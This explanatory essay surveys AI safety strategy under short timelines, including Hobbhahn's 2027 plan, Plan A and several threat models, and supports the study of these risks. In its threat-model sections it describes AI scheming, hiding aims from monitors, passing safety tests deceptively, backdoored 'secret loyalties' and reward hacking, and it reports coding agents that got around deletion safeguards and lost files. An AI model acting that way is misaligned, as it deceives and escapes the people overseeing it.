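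In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AI could take over the world*, Karnofsky named four things humanity needs, not all of them technical: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security.

### Hobbhahn's plan for 2027

Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, treated the early date as a real forecast. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, but he wrote the post in a personal capacity. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had already written a checklist of what a developer would have to get right as it approaches transformative AI and afterwards. Hobbhahn found both this checklist and Karnofsky's nearcast insufficient for the stakes, though he granted that neither author had meant to write an extensive plan.

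His median forecast was that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company with no loss in capability. By 2028, companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers, and by 2030 billions of superhuman AIs would be working throughout society. He thought anyone who gave this forecast more than a 10% chance should want a plan for it.

Hobbhahn imagines a company whose leaders tell him they will build AGI by 2027 and will carry out his plan if it delays them by no more than three months. He assumes little else will change in the two or three years available. Researchers improve their present tools but make no major breakthrough, and developers build AGI from the same basic kind of model they already use. Governments may turn some voluntary safety commitments into law, but they sign no major treaty, and nobody is willing to stop racing.

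He expects a catastrophe by default unless two things then go right. First, the company must protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to at least the fourth of five security levels in a report by the think tank RAND. Otherwise a thief could steal the model, or the model could copy itself out. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up research, perhaps tenfold, must not be scheming successfully, meaning that it has no hidden aims, or that people can detect them or stop it from acting on them.

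If both conditions hold, the company can give much of the remaining safety work to the AI. Hobbhahn hopes that the AI could fit a century of human safety research into less than a year. Before 2027, people would then only have to reach the point where they can safely delegate the problem of aligning systems far beyond human level, rather than solve it themselves.

The plan has two layers. The first consists of measures Hobbhahn considers indispensable, nearly all of which extend something that already existed in January 2025. Models at that time wrote out much of their reasoning before answering. Hobbhahn wants developers to keep that reasoning readable and truthful, even if ordinary uses cost twice as much and high-stakes uses five times as much. Developers can then monitor both reasoning and actions for signs of scheming. He considers good monitoring cheap and neglected, and wants every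 AI company to have a full team working on it, prioritizing the AI agents the company uses internally.

If models stop reasoning in a readable way, the main defence becomes control, meaning precautions that should prevent harm even if the model is scheming. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, developed this approach, and Hobbhahn wants about 100 times as much of it, applied to the most advanced systems. The rest of the first layer supports these defences with better tests, tighter security and a much deeper understanding of when and why models scheme. For example, he suggests searching 100 million real model responses for signs of scheming, which he thinks would take little effort for anyone with access to the data.

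The second layer, which is important but has lower priority, contains better training methods for near-term models, continued fundamental research, more openness about companies' safety plans, and a safety-first culture. He thinks companies probably can't develop that culture in time, since its closest parallel is in the military. He therefore recommends a second plan that assumes the culture is inadequate and restricts what most employees can do.

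Hobbhahn says a great plan would have a third, fourth and fifth layer, but he doesn't say what belongs in them. He also admits his plan is inconsistent in places. For example, a company that refuses to pause for more than three months might also refuse to pay extra for readable reasoning.

One commenter liked the plan but rejected Hobbhahn's claim that every first-layer measure was indispensable. The commenter thought readable, truthful reasoning plus monitoring would very likely be enough to stop the first research-accelerating AI from scheming successfully. Hobbhahn conceded that he had put the point too strongly, and said he meant that leaving out any of these measures would create more risk than humanity should accept. The two agreed on much of the work but disagreed about how dangerous a monitored model would be, and therefore about whether a second line of defence is essential or only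 useful.

### The quick-payoff rule and the work it demotes

Karnofsky's and Hobbhahn's plans both favor, as a rule of thumb, methods that already exist, that fit the AI systems now in use, and that current developers could adopt before the deadline. This rule is the payoff-delay calculation with all the probability placed on one early date.

Hobbhahn's own forecast is less extreme, since a median of 2027 leaves up to half the probability for later years. A reader who gives his scenario only a 10% chance has good reason to want somebody working on his plan, but little reason to abandon a promising ten-year project for it. The plan is advice for one scenario, and readers who apply it to the whole field are assuming something about the scenario's probability, or the leverage of working on it, that Hobbhahn doesn't defend.

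Writing on short timelines is most explicit about giving fundamental research lower priority. Hobbhahn wants this research to continue, but he writes that with short timelines "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet". He means fields such as scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He still puts some interpretability work in his first layer, such as a simple detector that flags suspicious activity inside a model, because developers could use it soon. Completely reverse-engineering a network would take much longer, and he expects no breakthrough of that kind before 2027. He also wants researchers to try their best current tools on realistic problems, even if the tools are imperfect.

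More abstract theory fares worse. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post says that people in this field usually have no plan for short timelines because they assume that "in short timelines, we die". They think nobody yet knows how to specify an AI's goals precisely enough to survive strong optimisation. Someone this pessimistic about short timelines has reason to prepare for longer ones instead of switching to quick work.

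Neither layer includes training newcomers or slowly building institutions. Hobbhahn doesn't argue against them, but a student who needs four years to become a useful researcher can't help a company that will build AGI in two. Ord thinks the field already undervalues these kinds of work.

Even within Hobbhahn's plan, an early date is sometimes a reason to begin a slow project at once. Some security measures take several years to develop, and a company may not feel that it needs them until it automates its own research. To have them ready by then, it has to start long before. Hobbhahn expects that companies can't reach the highest security level within two or three years, so they'll have to choose which parts to build first. Companies were some way from meeting even his minimum. One commenter noted that Google's own safety framework implied security below the third level, although a former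 Google employee thought the commenter had overlooked how well the company's defences worked together.

Theory may also become more valuable if AI systems can soon run experiments. People might then do better to write 100 research proposals for those systems than to run a few experiments themselves. Hobbhahn raises this possibility but says he hasn't thought it through.

### A government plan with the same deadline

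In the most important reply to Hobbhahn, a commenter named Akash accepted his date but pointed out that his plan assumes governments won't react in time, which leaves the work to AI companies and researchers who can influence them. Akash found this assumption plausible but described another plan for people who bet that governments will react in time. They would expect technical tools to be insufficient while companies are racing, and would look to the US government to oversee AI development, restrain the race and greatly improve security.

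On this plan, people would demonstrate dangerous capabilities to officials. They would find the best people to explain the risks to senior policymakers and have them practise answering objections. They would help governments detect and respond to emergencies, and work out what the other companies should do if one pulls far ahead. They would also prepare detailed proposals that officials could use if they suddenly became much more worried, which might include designs for a national or international AI project and methods for verifying that companies or countries obey the rules.

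Most of this work could start immediately, so it meets the demand for speed as well as Hobbhahn's list does. Its success would depend on how governments behave. Akash thought this was very uncertain, partly because ChatGPT had drawn the US government into AI much more than many people expected, and partly because the government has sometimes changed its national security policy abruptly, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hobbhahn welcomed the idea and hoped that someone would write a full plan that relied mainly on governance.

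Another commenter worried instead about models that anyone can download. If better algorithms soon let small groups build dangerous AI, protecting the leading company's model achieves little, and this commenter was about 80% confident that we live in such a world. Someone else replied that governing AI would then be nearly hopeless, and that they would put almost all the effort into technical safety and defences against misuse, such as making biotechnology less risky.

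All of these people were planning for the same few years, but what they planned to do depended mostly on what they thought the danger was and what would reduce it. Someone who fears a scheming model inside a well-guarded company monitors the model, while someone who fears the AI race itself works on US policy. Hobbhahn wrote that a better version of his own plan would state where the risk comes from and how large it is, and would connect those assumptions much more closely to the proposed actions.

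The evidence for this is only a forum discussion, and none of these commenters said what they would recommend if AI were 20 years away. Some of the priorities also depended on the date. Hobbhahn expected no scientific breakthroughs and no major treaty because the timeline was short, and he placed fundamental research in the second layer for the same reason. A short timeline can therefore rule out the slowest projects and still leave a wide choice among the others.

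People disagree about which projects are slow. Hobbhahn assumes that governments won't conclude a major treaty within two or three years. A commenter who had helped write a treaty proposal thought the United States and China could reach an agreement within a year, or even weeks, if governments and the public became alarmed. Whether a treaty could come soon enough to help therefore depends on forecasts of politics as well as AI.

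### Plan A: moving the deadline

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a plan to push back the deadline. *AI 2040* (2026) presents the scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The forum thread *AI 2040* lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo.

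These people think time is short. When Kokotajlo discussed the plan that month in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his median forecast for the full automation of AI research and development was the end of 2028, only about a year later than the milestone in Hobbhahn's plan.

Plan A rests on a deal between the United States and China, with four principles. The first is to buy time by prohibiting the bursts of progress that would follow if AI systems automated AI research. The second is research transparency. Companies would publish what happens in the data centres where they train their most advanced models, though customers' conversations would stay private. The third is to let companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so that no project gains an overwhelming lead. The fourth is to make progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, the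 two sides would destroy the computing power they had added since signing it, so that a renewed race wouldn't be faster than the old one.

The two governments don't have to trust each other. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how they would check compliance. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow new chips to licensed data centres. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the large amounts of electricity that big data centres use. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips.

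In the early 2030s, the countries would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI was about as capable as the best human experts. Developers would keep these systems in secure data centres, under constant monitoring, and use them for alignment research. The countries would continue towards superintelligence only once that research had succeeded.

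Like Hobbhahn's plan, this leaves much of the alignment problem for closely monitored AIs to solve. But Hobbhahn works within a company's three-month limit on delay, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a few months would probably not be enough, even with expert-level AI to help. A misaligned model might hide its aims until it no longer had to, so developers couldn't just test for the failure and fix it. They might also have to pause several times on the way to superintelligence and redo some training. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if people did all the research themselves. Hobbhahn is trying to give the best plan for a company that allows only three months, and doesn't claim that this is a comfortable margin.

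The plans also differ on concentration of power. In Hobbhahn's default scenario, one or a few American projects keep their best models from the public and use them mainly for safety research, and he also assumes that company leaders are trustworthy. Plan A treats this kind of concentration as one of the main dangers. Kokotajlo ranks it second of five, below loss of control and above a world war, mass unemployment and misuse by weak actors. This is why Plan A requires companies to reveal what values they train into their models and lets competitors catch up, two measures that a plan meant only to catch a scheming model wouldn't need.

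Plan A asks for enormous political change, which its writers know they may not get. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he still thinks it is good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

His estimates of the danger help explain why he finds such long odds worth pursuing. He thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the present race continues, and he gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A. If we treat the two outcomes as comparable and put the first at 50%, adopting Plan A would reduce the risk by 35 percentage points. A campaign that raised the chance of adoption by one point would then reduce the overall risk by about a third of a point. Someone who thought the race only 20%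 likely to end in catastrophe would expect Plan A to reduce the risk by 5 points, one seventh as much, and would have much less reason to choose politics over technical work.

The plan does include work for the next year or two. Kokotajlo wants engineers to build devices that verify what data centres are doing, and equipment that would let existing data centres serve customers but not train large new models. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars. He also wants the US government to recruit AI experts, track chips, protect whistleblowers and limit the share of computing power that companies spend on research. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Some of these projects could produce results as quickly as Hobbhahn's monitors, but their main purpose is to make a later agreement cheaper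 and easier to enforce. Alexander mentions that he recently recommended grants to organisations developing the verification technology, though the plan may not have influenced that funding.

Plan A also changes the case against slow work. The payoff-delay calculation assumes that a planner can predict the arrival date but not change it, whereas a successful slowdown would delay it. Suppose someone is sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 unless governments intervene. Under the estimates for Plan A, a project that pays off in 2036 still has a 5% to 20% chance of being in time, before allowing for the risk that the deal fails. This greatly reduces the project's expected value but doesn't make it worthless, and some projects would be far more valuable after a slowdown than before it. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), the AI Futures Project lists research on topics such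 as economic modelling, the design of regulators and the limits of persuasion by AI, and notes that many of these proposals matter only if something like Plan A has already slowed AI down.

Others have also tried to push the deadline back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of an example treaty. The treaty's proponents concede that it would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaks of sensitive information and impose costs on industry, but they think racing would be worse.

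The early date still matters. The forum post *Total research transparency would be nice* notes that Plan A is meant for a world in which AI would otherwise reach superintelligence within a few years *and* alignment is very difficult. Alexander says that if AI is merely going to produce a few clever innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of this really matters. Whether powerful AI is close is an action crux for him, although his remark combines the date with the size of the change. Once someone agrees that powerful AI is close, the date no longer helps them choose between better monitoring inside a company and a treaty between two rival powers.

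Even the length of the delay depends on beliefs about the danger. Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much beyond 2040. Arms-control agreements tend to break down. Russia and the United States let New START, their last nuclear arms treaty, expire in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might also be able to build a dangerous AI after more than a decade. As hardware and algorithms improve, small groups might eventually be able to build one too.

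Some people who share the AI Futures Project's fears want to wait longer. In the comments on the forum announcement of *AI 2040*, several preferred an indefinite halt (Plan S in the scenario) or limits on computing power that might provide 15 to 30 years. One commenter wanted to use the extra time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. One of the scenario's writers replied that raising everyone's intelligence that much would be almost impossible in less than 30 years. The commenter suspected that their real disagreement was about alignment, which the commenter thought was far harder than Plan A's writers did. Someone who believes alignment is that hard can think a project lasting several decades is sensible even if superintelligence would arrive by default in 2030, because the first task is then to stop anyone from building it.

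## How does the expected form of harm change the value of a project?

The payoff-delay calculation gives the chance that a project will be ready in time, but the project's value also depends on whether it guards against the danger that arises. AI could cause great harm in at least five ways. These require different work by different people, and some measures against one make another more likely.

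### Takeover by scheming systems

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) searches public sources for real incidents of AI scheming. It counts a misaligned AI as scheming only if it hides its aims, abilities or actions from people. In some of the incidents, coding agents got around safeguards meant to stop them from deleting files, and important files were lost. The worry is that future systems might do the same in a military network or a power grid.

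A customer or regulator who sees only an AI's final answers may notice nothing wrong. Most of the work therefore falls to developers, who can read a model's reasoning, examine its internals and change its training, and to outside testers with the same access. They need the kinds of tests, monitors and control measures in Hobbhahn's plan. Governments can require these measures or give companies more time to act on the results.

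If the expected harm comes from a scheming model rather than its customers, rules about what the model may tell customers do almost nothing to prevent it. Releasing the model for anyone to download could do harm, because nobody could recall it after discovering its aims. Even a safety test can do harm if the model recognises the test, behaves well and leaves its developers more confident.

### Damage without a hidden plan

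An AI can also cause harm by making mistakes or by following instructions that don't match what people wanted. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, mentions an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game. It kept scoring by circling one area and hitting the same targets instead of heading for the finish line. A test for concealed aims would not have caught this problem, because the AI wasn't hiding anything.

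Narayanan and Kapoor give the main responsibility for preventing accidents to the companies that develop and deploy AI, with regulators filling the gaps that market forces leave. In their example of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, while Cruise took more risks and fell behind after it lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of this difference in success. Social media is their counterexample. Social harm is hard to trace to the software that chooses what people see there, so competition has done little to make that software safer.

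Useful projects on this route include specifying tasks more clearly, running trials in realistic conditions, building backup systems and limiting what an AI may do without approval. Much of this is ordinary safety engineering, and a hospital or an electricity company may be better placed to do it than an AI company.

### Misuse by people

A perfectly obedient model does not protect against a user who wants to hurt people. Developers usually respond by training models to refuse dangerous requests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals deter casual criminals, but they consider refusals very easy to get around and doubt that anyone can fix this, because a model often has too little information to determine what its work is for.

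They give the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal someone's password. The attacker might ask one model to summarise an employee's social media posts and then ask for a friendly, persuasive message. Either request could come from an honest marketing department. Only the attacker's own software contains the whole plan, so the best defences are email filters, warnings in web browsers, secure operating systems and staff training.

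In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan extend the argument to biology, where an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. They recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures would also work against attackers who don't use AI and against a misaligned AI that tried to order the same materials. How well they work depends on how much practical skill an attacker still needs once AI can give detailed guidance.

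Some model-level safeguards could make things worse. If developers train their models to be useless at finding software flaws, the people who defend hospitals and power grids lose a good tool, while a determined attacker can train another model.

### Seizure of power by a small group

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse this route in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace those people. The head of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into systems that others will use, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government. Or a few insiders might keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design.

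An AI company can't handle this danger alone, because its own leaders may be the plotters. Davidson and his co-authors want companies to set and enforce rules against using AI for such plots, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several independent parties. They want governments to supervise AI projects more closely and to buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier.

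Better control over AI can make a coup easier, because a system that carries out every order is more useful to a plotter than an unreliable one. Developers could instead train military AI to refuse unlawful orders. But the AI would then need a standard that overrides the wishes of the people in charge, and anyone worried about AI scheming will ask how to verify what that standard is.

Measures that prevent human coups may also prevent some AI takeovers. A comment on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily bring in other people to keep it under control.

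### Gradual loss of human influence

People might also lose control of their future without anyone, human or AI, trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to labour. Workers spend their wages, so companies make what people want, and governments need citizens who pay taxes and keep public services running.

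If AI does nearly all the work better and more cheaply, this dependence ends. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, as is often true of governments with large oil revenues. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't, and the winners can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder version of this future, people are rich but decide very little. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities.

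Each AI might be following its instructions throughout, so Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems is not enough. Most of the work they propose is for legislators, economists and political scientists. They suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, counting how many major corporate decisions AI makes, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They also want AI delegates that can represent a person's interests at machine speed.

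The paper predicts that the restrictions will mostly be stopgaps. Companies will try harder to evade a rule the more profit it costs them, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't. Some remedies could backfire. For example, if the state pays everyone an income from AI profits, citizens will come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Even someone who considers this the most likely route to harm may therefore do more good by funding other work, unless they can fund research that could produce such a plan.

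*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long stall would give institutions more time to adapt and would weaken the case for putting this danger first.

### Restricting access or spreading it

People who fear misuse usually want fewer people to have the most capable models, whereas people who fear a coup want several independent groups to have them. Suppose a government allows only three companies to build advanced AI and forbids them to publish their models. Terrorists will find it harder to get an advanced model, but anyone who controls one of the companies, or the government that licenses them, will face fewer rivals.

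Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation, after the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect it to fail because many organisations already know how to build capable models and training keeps getting cheaper. Governments would need increasingly intrusive powers to keep the restrictions working. Many products would also rely on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect all of them. Similarly, worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

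Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Most of the measures they list, such as early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and compulsory accident reports, would help however AI develops. Others, such as encouraging competition and the release of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They call this tension "inescapable". For now, they would cautiously promote open models and be ready to change course.

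The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's account of AI's economic effects but not their view of its dangers. He argued that AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers didn't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government powers over what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in 2026 that openly available models are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions can provide a delay of a few months at most. They see some value in a short delay that lets defenders prepare, and they have little objection to voluntary tests before a model's release.

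The weakness of their position, which they largely concede, is that it depends on resilience that governments may not build. A president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, but protecting thousands of schools, hospitals and small government offices takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which the US federal government has struggled to provide. Without that effort, wide access to AI would leave many of these places exposed. Restriction has a similar weakness, because a delay of a few months achieves little if nobody uses it to repair anything.

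An official who fears a pandemic and one who fears a coup would have the same argument about licensing whether they expected transformative AI in 2030 or 2040, so a better forecast would not resolve this conflict. They might make more progress by discussing who gets access to a model. Sharing it with several vetted, independent groups, but not with the public, keeps it from most terrorists and prevents any one group from having sole control.

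### What both sides accept

In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and other opponents in this debate. They agree that nobody has solved alignment and that research on it deserves investment. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and they would not let current systems control data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They also support independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. They all think rapid AI progress inside a company would be dangerous if the company kept it secret.

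A funder who can't decide between the two views could therefore pay for audits or monitoring research, which both sides support. That support has not led to much action, however. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal measures even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

The joint article also describes a disagreement about how to control "strong AGI", which it defines as AI that can do virtually everything people do at least as well, but faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* side thinks alignment will be essential for such systems because it expects other methods of control to fail as AI becomes more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those other methods to remain useful, partly because they don't expect strong AGI soon. They accept that their framework would have failed or stopped being useful if companies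 developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI self-improvement will lead to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts this kind of self-improvement within two to ten years. An early arrival of superintelligence would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the danger as well as their forecast. New evidence about the speed of AI research could move them towards supporting restrictions, but open models would still help both defenders and potential attackers.

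### Do AI systems need real goals to be dangerous?

Some people doubt that AI systems have goals, which would seem to make searching for hidden aims pointless. The disagreement is partly about whether AI systems have minds. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming with earlier attempts to show that apes could learn language. It recommends that researchers rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions and avoid describing AI in mental terms without good reason. It does not rule out scheming or an existential threat from AI.

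One reply is that goal-like behaviour is enough to make an AI dangerous. A chess program doesn't want anything in the way a person does, but it keeps finding moves that take its opponent's pieces. If an AI reliably gets around whatever stops it from gaining resources, its developers need to detect this, whether or not it has desires. Someone who denies that AI has a mind can still have good reason to fund tests for scheming.

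It matters more whether AI behaviour consistently leads towards some unwanted outcome. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error. A model that chooses the same wrong answer every time has high bias, as would a model that steadily pursued the wrong goal. Variance is the inconsistent part, as when a model gives a different wrong answer on each attempt. The researchers divided variance by total error to get a score from 0, where every error is consistent, to 1, where every error is inconsistent.

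They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. When the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors was inconsistent. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones, but the trend was flat or reversed on the hardest questions, where the data were noisy.

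Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. They think this makes it relatively more important to research badly specified goals and reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well in training. The kind of failure also affects which safeguards work. Running a system several times and combining the answers can remove inconsistent errors, but it would do little against a system that steadily pursues a misaligned goal, because every run might give the same false answer.

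These results are weak evidence against scheming. The score measures a share of the errors, not how much harm they do, and one consistent attempt to gain power could do more damage than thousands of random mistakes. The main tests had known correct answers and did not involve an AI working for months. The models also date from 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the danger for a different reason. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk may be zero and more research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. They also point out that companies try AI on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If a shop robot broke traffic laws because its owner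 had told it to hurry, the owner would shut it down long before it controlled anything critical.

That argument works for systems that fail openly, but a scheming system would pass the early trials and misbehave only after it had gained power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem, and note that defenders can examine the AI's internals and use other AI systems to help. People who expect superintelligence doubt that these advantages will last. Research on whether today's methods can catch a deceptive model is valuable to both groups because the result could change what either does next.

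If AI systems don't pursue consistent aims of their own, tests for such aims lose most of their value. Work to prevent human misuse, accidents and concentrated power keeps its value, as does work on gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any plan by the AI. Some of the detection tools would still be useful, because a person might have planted a secret loyalty in a system that would never have developed one by itself.

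### Comparing the danger with the delay

A simple calculation illustrates how much these beliefs can matter. Suppose several projects each guard against a single route, and each would remove the same fraction of its route's risk if ready in time. A project's value is then proportional to its chance of being ready in time multiplied by its route's share of the total risk. In the table, the chances for 2029, 2033 and 2037 come from Kokotajlo's spring forecast, while the last row and the two risk shares are invented.

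| Project | Chance that it is in time | Value if its route has 70% of the risk | Value if its route has 10% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays off from January 2029 | 72% | 0.504 | 0.072 |
| Pays off from January 2033 | 37% | 0.259 | 0.037 |
| Pays off from January 2037 | 24% | 0.168 | 0.024 |
| Takes ten years, for someone who expects AI very soon | 5% | 0.035 | 0.005 |

If a researcher lowers a route's share from 70% to 10%, the value of a project on that route falls to a seventh. Finishing in 2033 instead of 2029 cuts the value only by about half. The slower project on the 70% route is worth 3.6 times as much as the faster one on the 10% route (0.259 against 0.072).

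The sevenfold effect requires a very large change of mind. A researcher who lowered their estimate of scheming's share of the risk from 40% to 30% would reduce the project's value by only a quarter. The reason the share fell also matters. Suppose someone sees a 10% risk of catastrophe and attributes 70% of it to scheming, so scheming contributes seven percentage points. They then learn that coups are much more likely than they thought, and their estimate of the total risk rises to 20%. Scheming now accounts for only 35% of the risk but still contributes seven points, so a project against scheming prevents as much harm as before.

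The value of a broader project depends less on the threat model. For example, an audit scheme might be a quarter as effective as a specialised project but work on every route. Before any discount for delay, it is worth 0.25 however the risk is divided among the routes. The specialised project is better only if its route has more than 25% of the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to all these percentages. They argue that nobody has good grounds for assigning probabilities to AI catastrophes, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models. Forecasters' guesses, they add, often differ by a factor of ten or more. They recommend policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong, which favours the audit scheme.

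Whether a project is expected to help or harm can also depend on which danger someone thinks is more likely. Suppose a licensing rule would cut the risk from misuse by a fifth and raise the risk of a coup by a fifth. Someone who puts these risks at 5% and 1% respectively would expect the rule to lower the total risk by 0.8 percentage points, while someone who puts them at 1% and 5% would expect it to raise the total by the same amount. By contrast, a late date in the payoff-delay calculation can only shrink a project's effect towards zero.

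Still, a short enough timeline outweighs any difference in risk shares. For someone who sees a 5% chance of having ten years, a ten-year project on the route with 70% of the risk is worth 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. That is about half the 0.072 for the project that pays off in 2029 on the route with 10% of the risk. That person would probably also give the faster project less than a 72% chance of paying off in time, but it stays ahead as long as that chance is above 35%. Even if the ten-year project's route had all the risk, the project would be worth only 0.05.

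Under Kokotajlo's spring forecast, a project that pays off in January 2037 on the 70% route is worth 0.168, more than twice as much as the faster project on the 10% route. The faster project is worth more only when the chance of having enough time for the slow one falls below about 10%, and his forecast was not that extreme. Below that level, the slow project needs another advantage, such as a much larger effect if it succeeds or a chance of delaying AI's arrival.

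## Do timelines matter in their own right, or only through what they imply about the danger?

The comparison of danger with delay treated them as separate inputs, but people often base their view of the danger on when they expect powerful AI to arrive. Someone who expects it in 2028 usually pictures a more capable version of today's language models, built by one of today's companies. Someone who expects it in 2060 may picture a different kind of system, built by someone else. If the second person comes to expect it in 2028 and changes projects, the reason may be the nearer deadline or the new picture of what they have to make safe.

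### Wentworth's 18-month rule

In August 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022) that timelines hardly matter unless they are very short. He estimated that implementing the best current alignment idea, running basic tests and deploying it would take about 18 months. He thought the real figure was probably under six months, but raised his estimate because people tend to underestimate how long projects take.

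If takeoff is more than 18 months away, researchers have time to look for a better idea before implementing one, so they should work on improving their basic understanding, whether through theory or experiments. Whether takeoff is 10, 30 or 100 years away may greatly affect humanity's chances of survival, but on this argument it doesn't change what a researcher should do this year.

Recruitment has a longer limit, about five years. A research group might choose between a brilliant student who needs three to five years of study and an experienced person who can contribute now but is unlikely to improve much. If AGI is more than five years away, Wentworth would invest heavily in recruitment and mentoring.

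The 18-month figure comes from software engineering. Wentworth told a commenter that when a competent team takes longer than that, it has usually run into an unsolved research problem. This is a reasonable estimate for code that a developer wants to use, but some safety measures involve much more than code. Hobbhahn's plan for 2027 includes security measures that take several years to develop. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, a reply to Wentworth, proposes a secure environment where developers could test dangerous models, and warns that persuading researchers to use it consistently may also take time.

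A longer delay would extend the period over which dates matter, but that period would still have a limit. When a commenter asked what would follow if deployment took five years, Wentworth said he would care a little about the difference between 10 and 100 years, but still mostly not about the difference between 30 and 100. If AI takes over much of the engineering, the delay shrinks and dates matter over an even shorter period.

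### Is unfinished research useful?

The argument also works only if research is useful no matter when it stops. The payoff-delay calculation gives a ten-year project no value if AI arrives in year eight. Wentworth's rule instead assumes that by then the researchers will have found something better than they had at the start, and can spend the last 18 months putting it into practice.

A commenter doubted this, using the example of self-driving cars. A company that wants an impressive demonstration soon can use detailed maps, special road markings and many hand-written rules, but one that wants a car to drive anywhere would probably train one large system end to end and might have little to show for years. The commenter thought some alignment research, such as attempts to define what an agent is, was like the second approach.

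Wentworth agreed that this disagreement was important. He thinks the most valuable theoretical progress solves problems that block many different approaches, so each solution helps several of them straight away. His own research on abstraction began with questions about agent foundations, but he thought it might also help people interpret neural networks. He suspects that a line of theory with no such uses along the way is on the wrong track. Someone who rejects this view of how research progresses has good reason to care whether AI is 10 or 30 years away.

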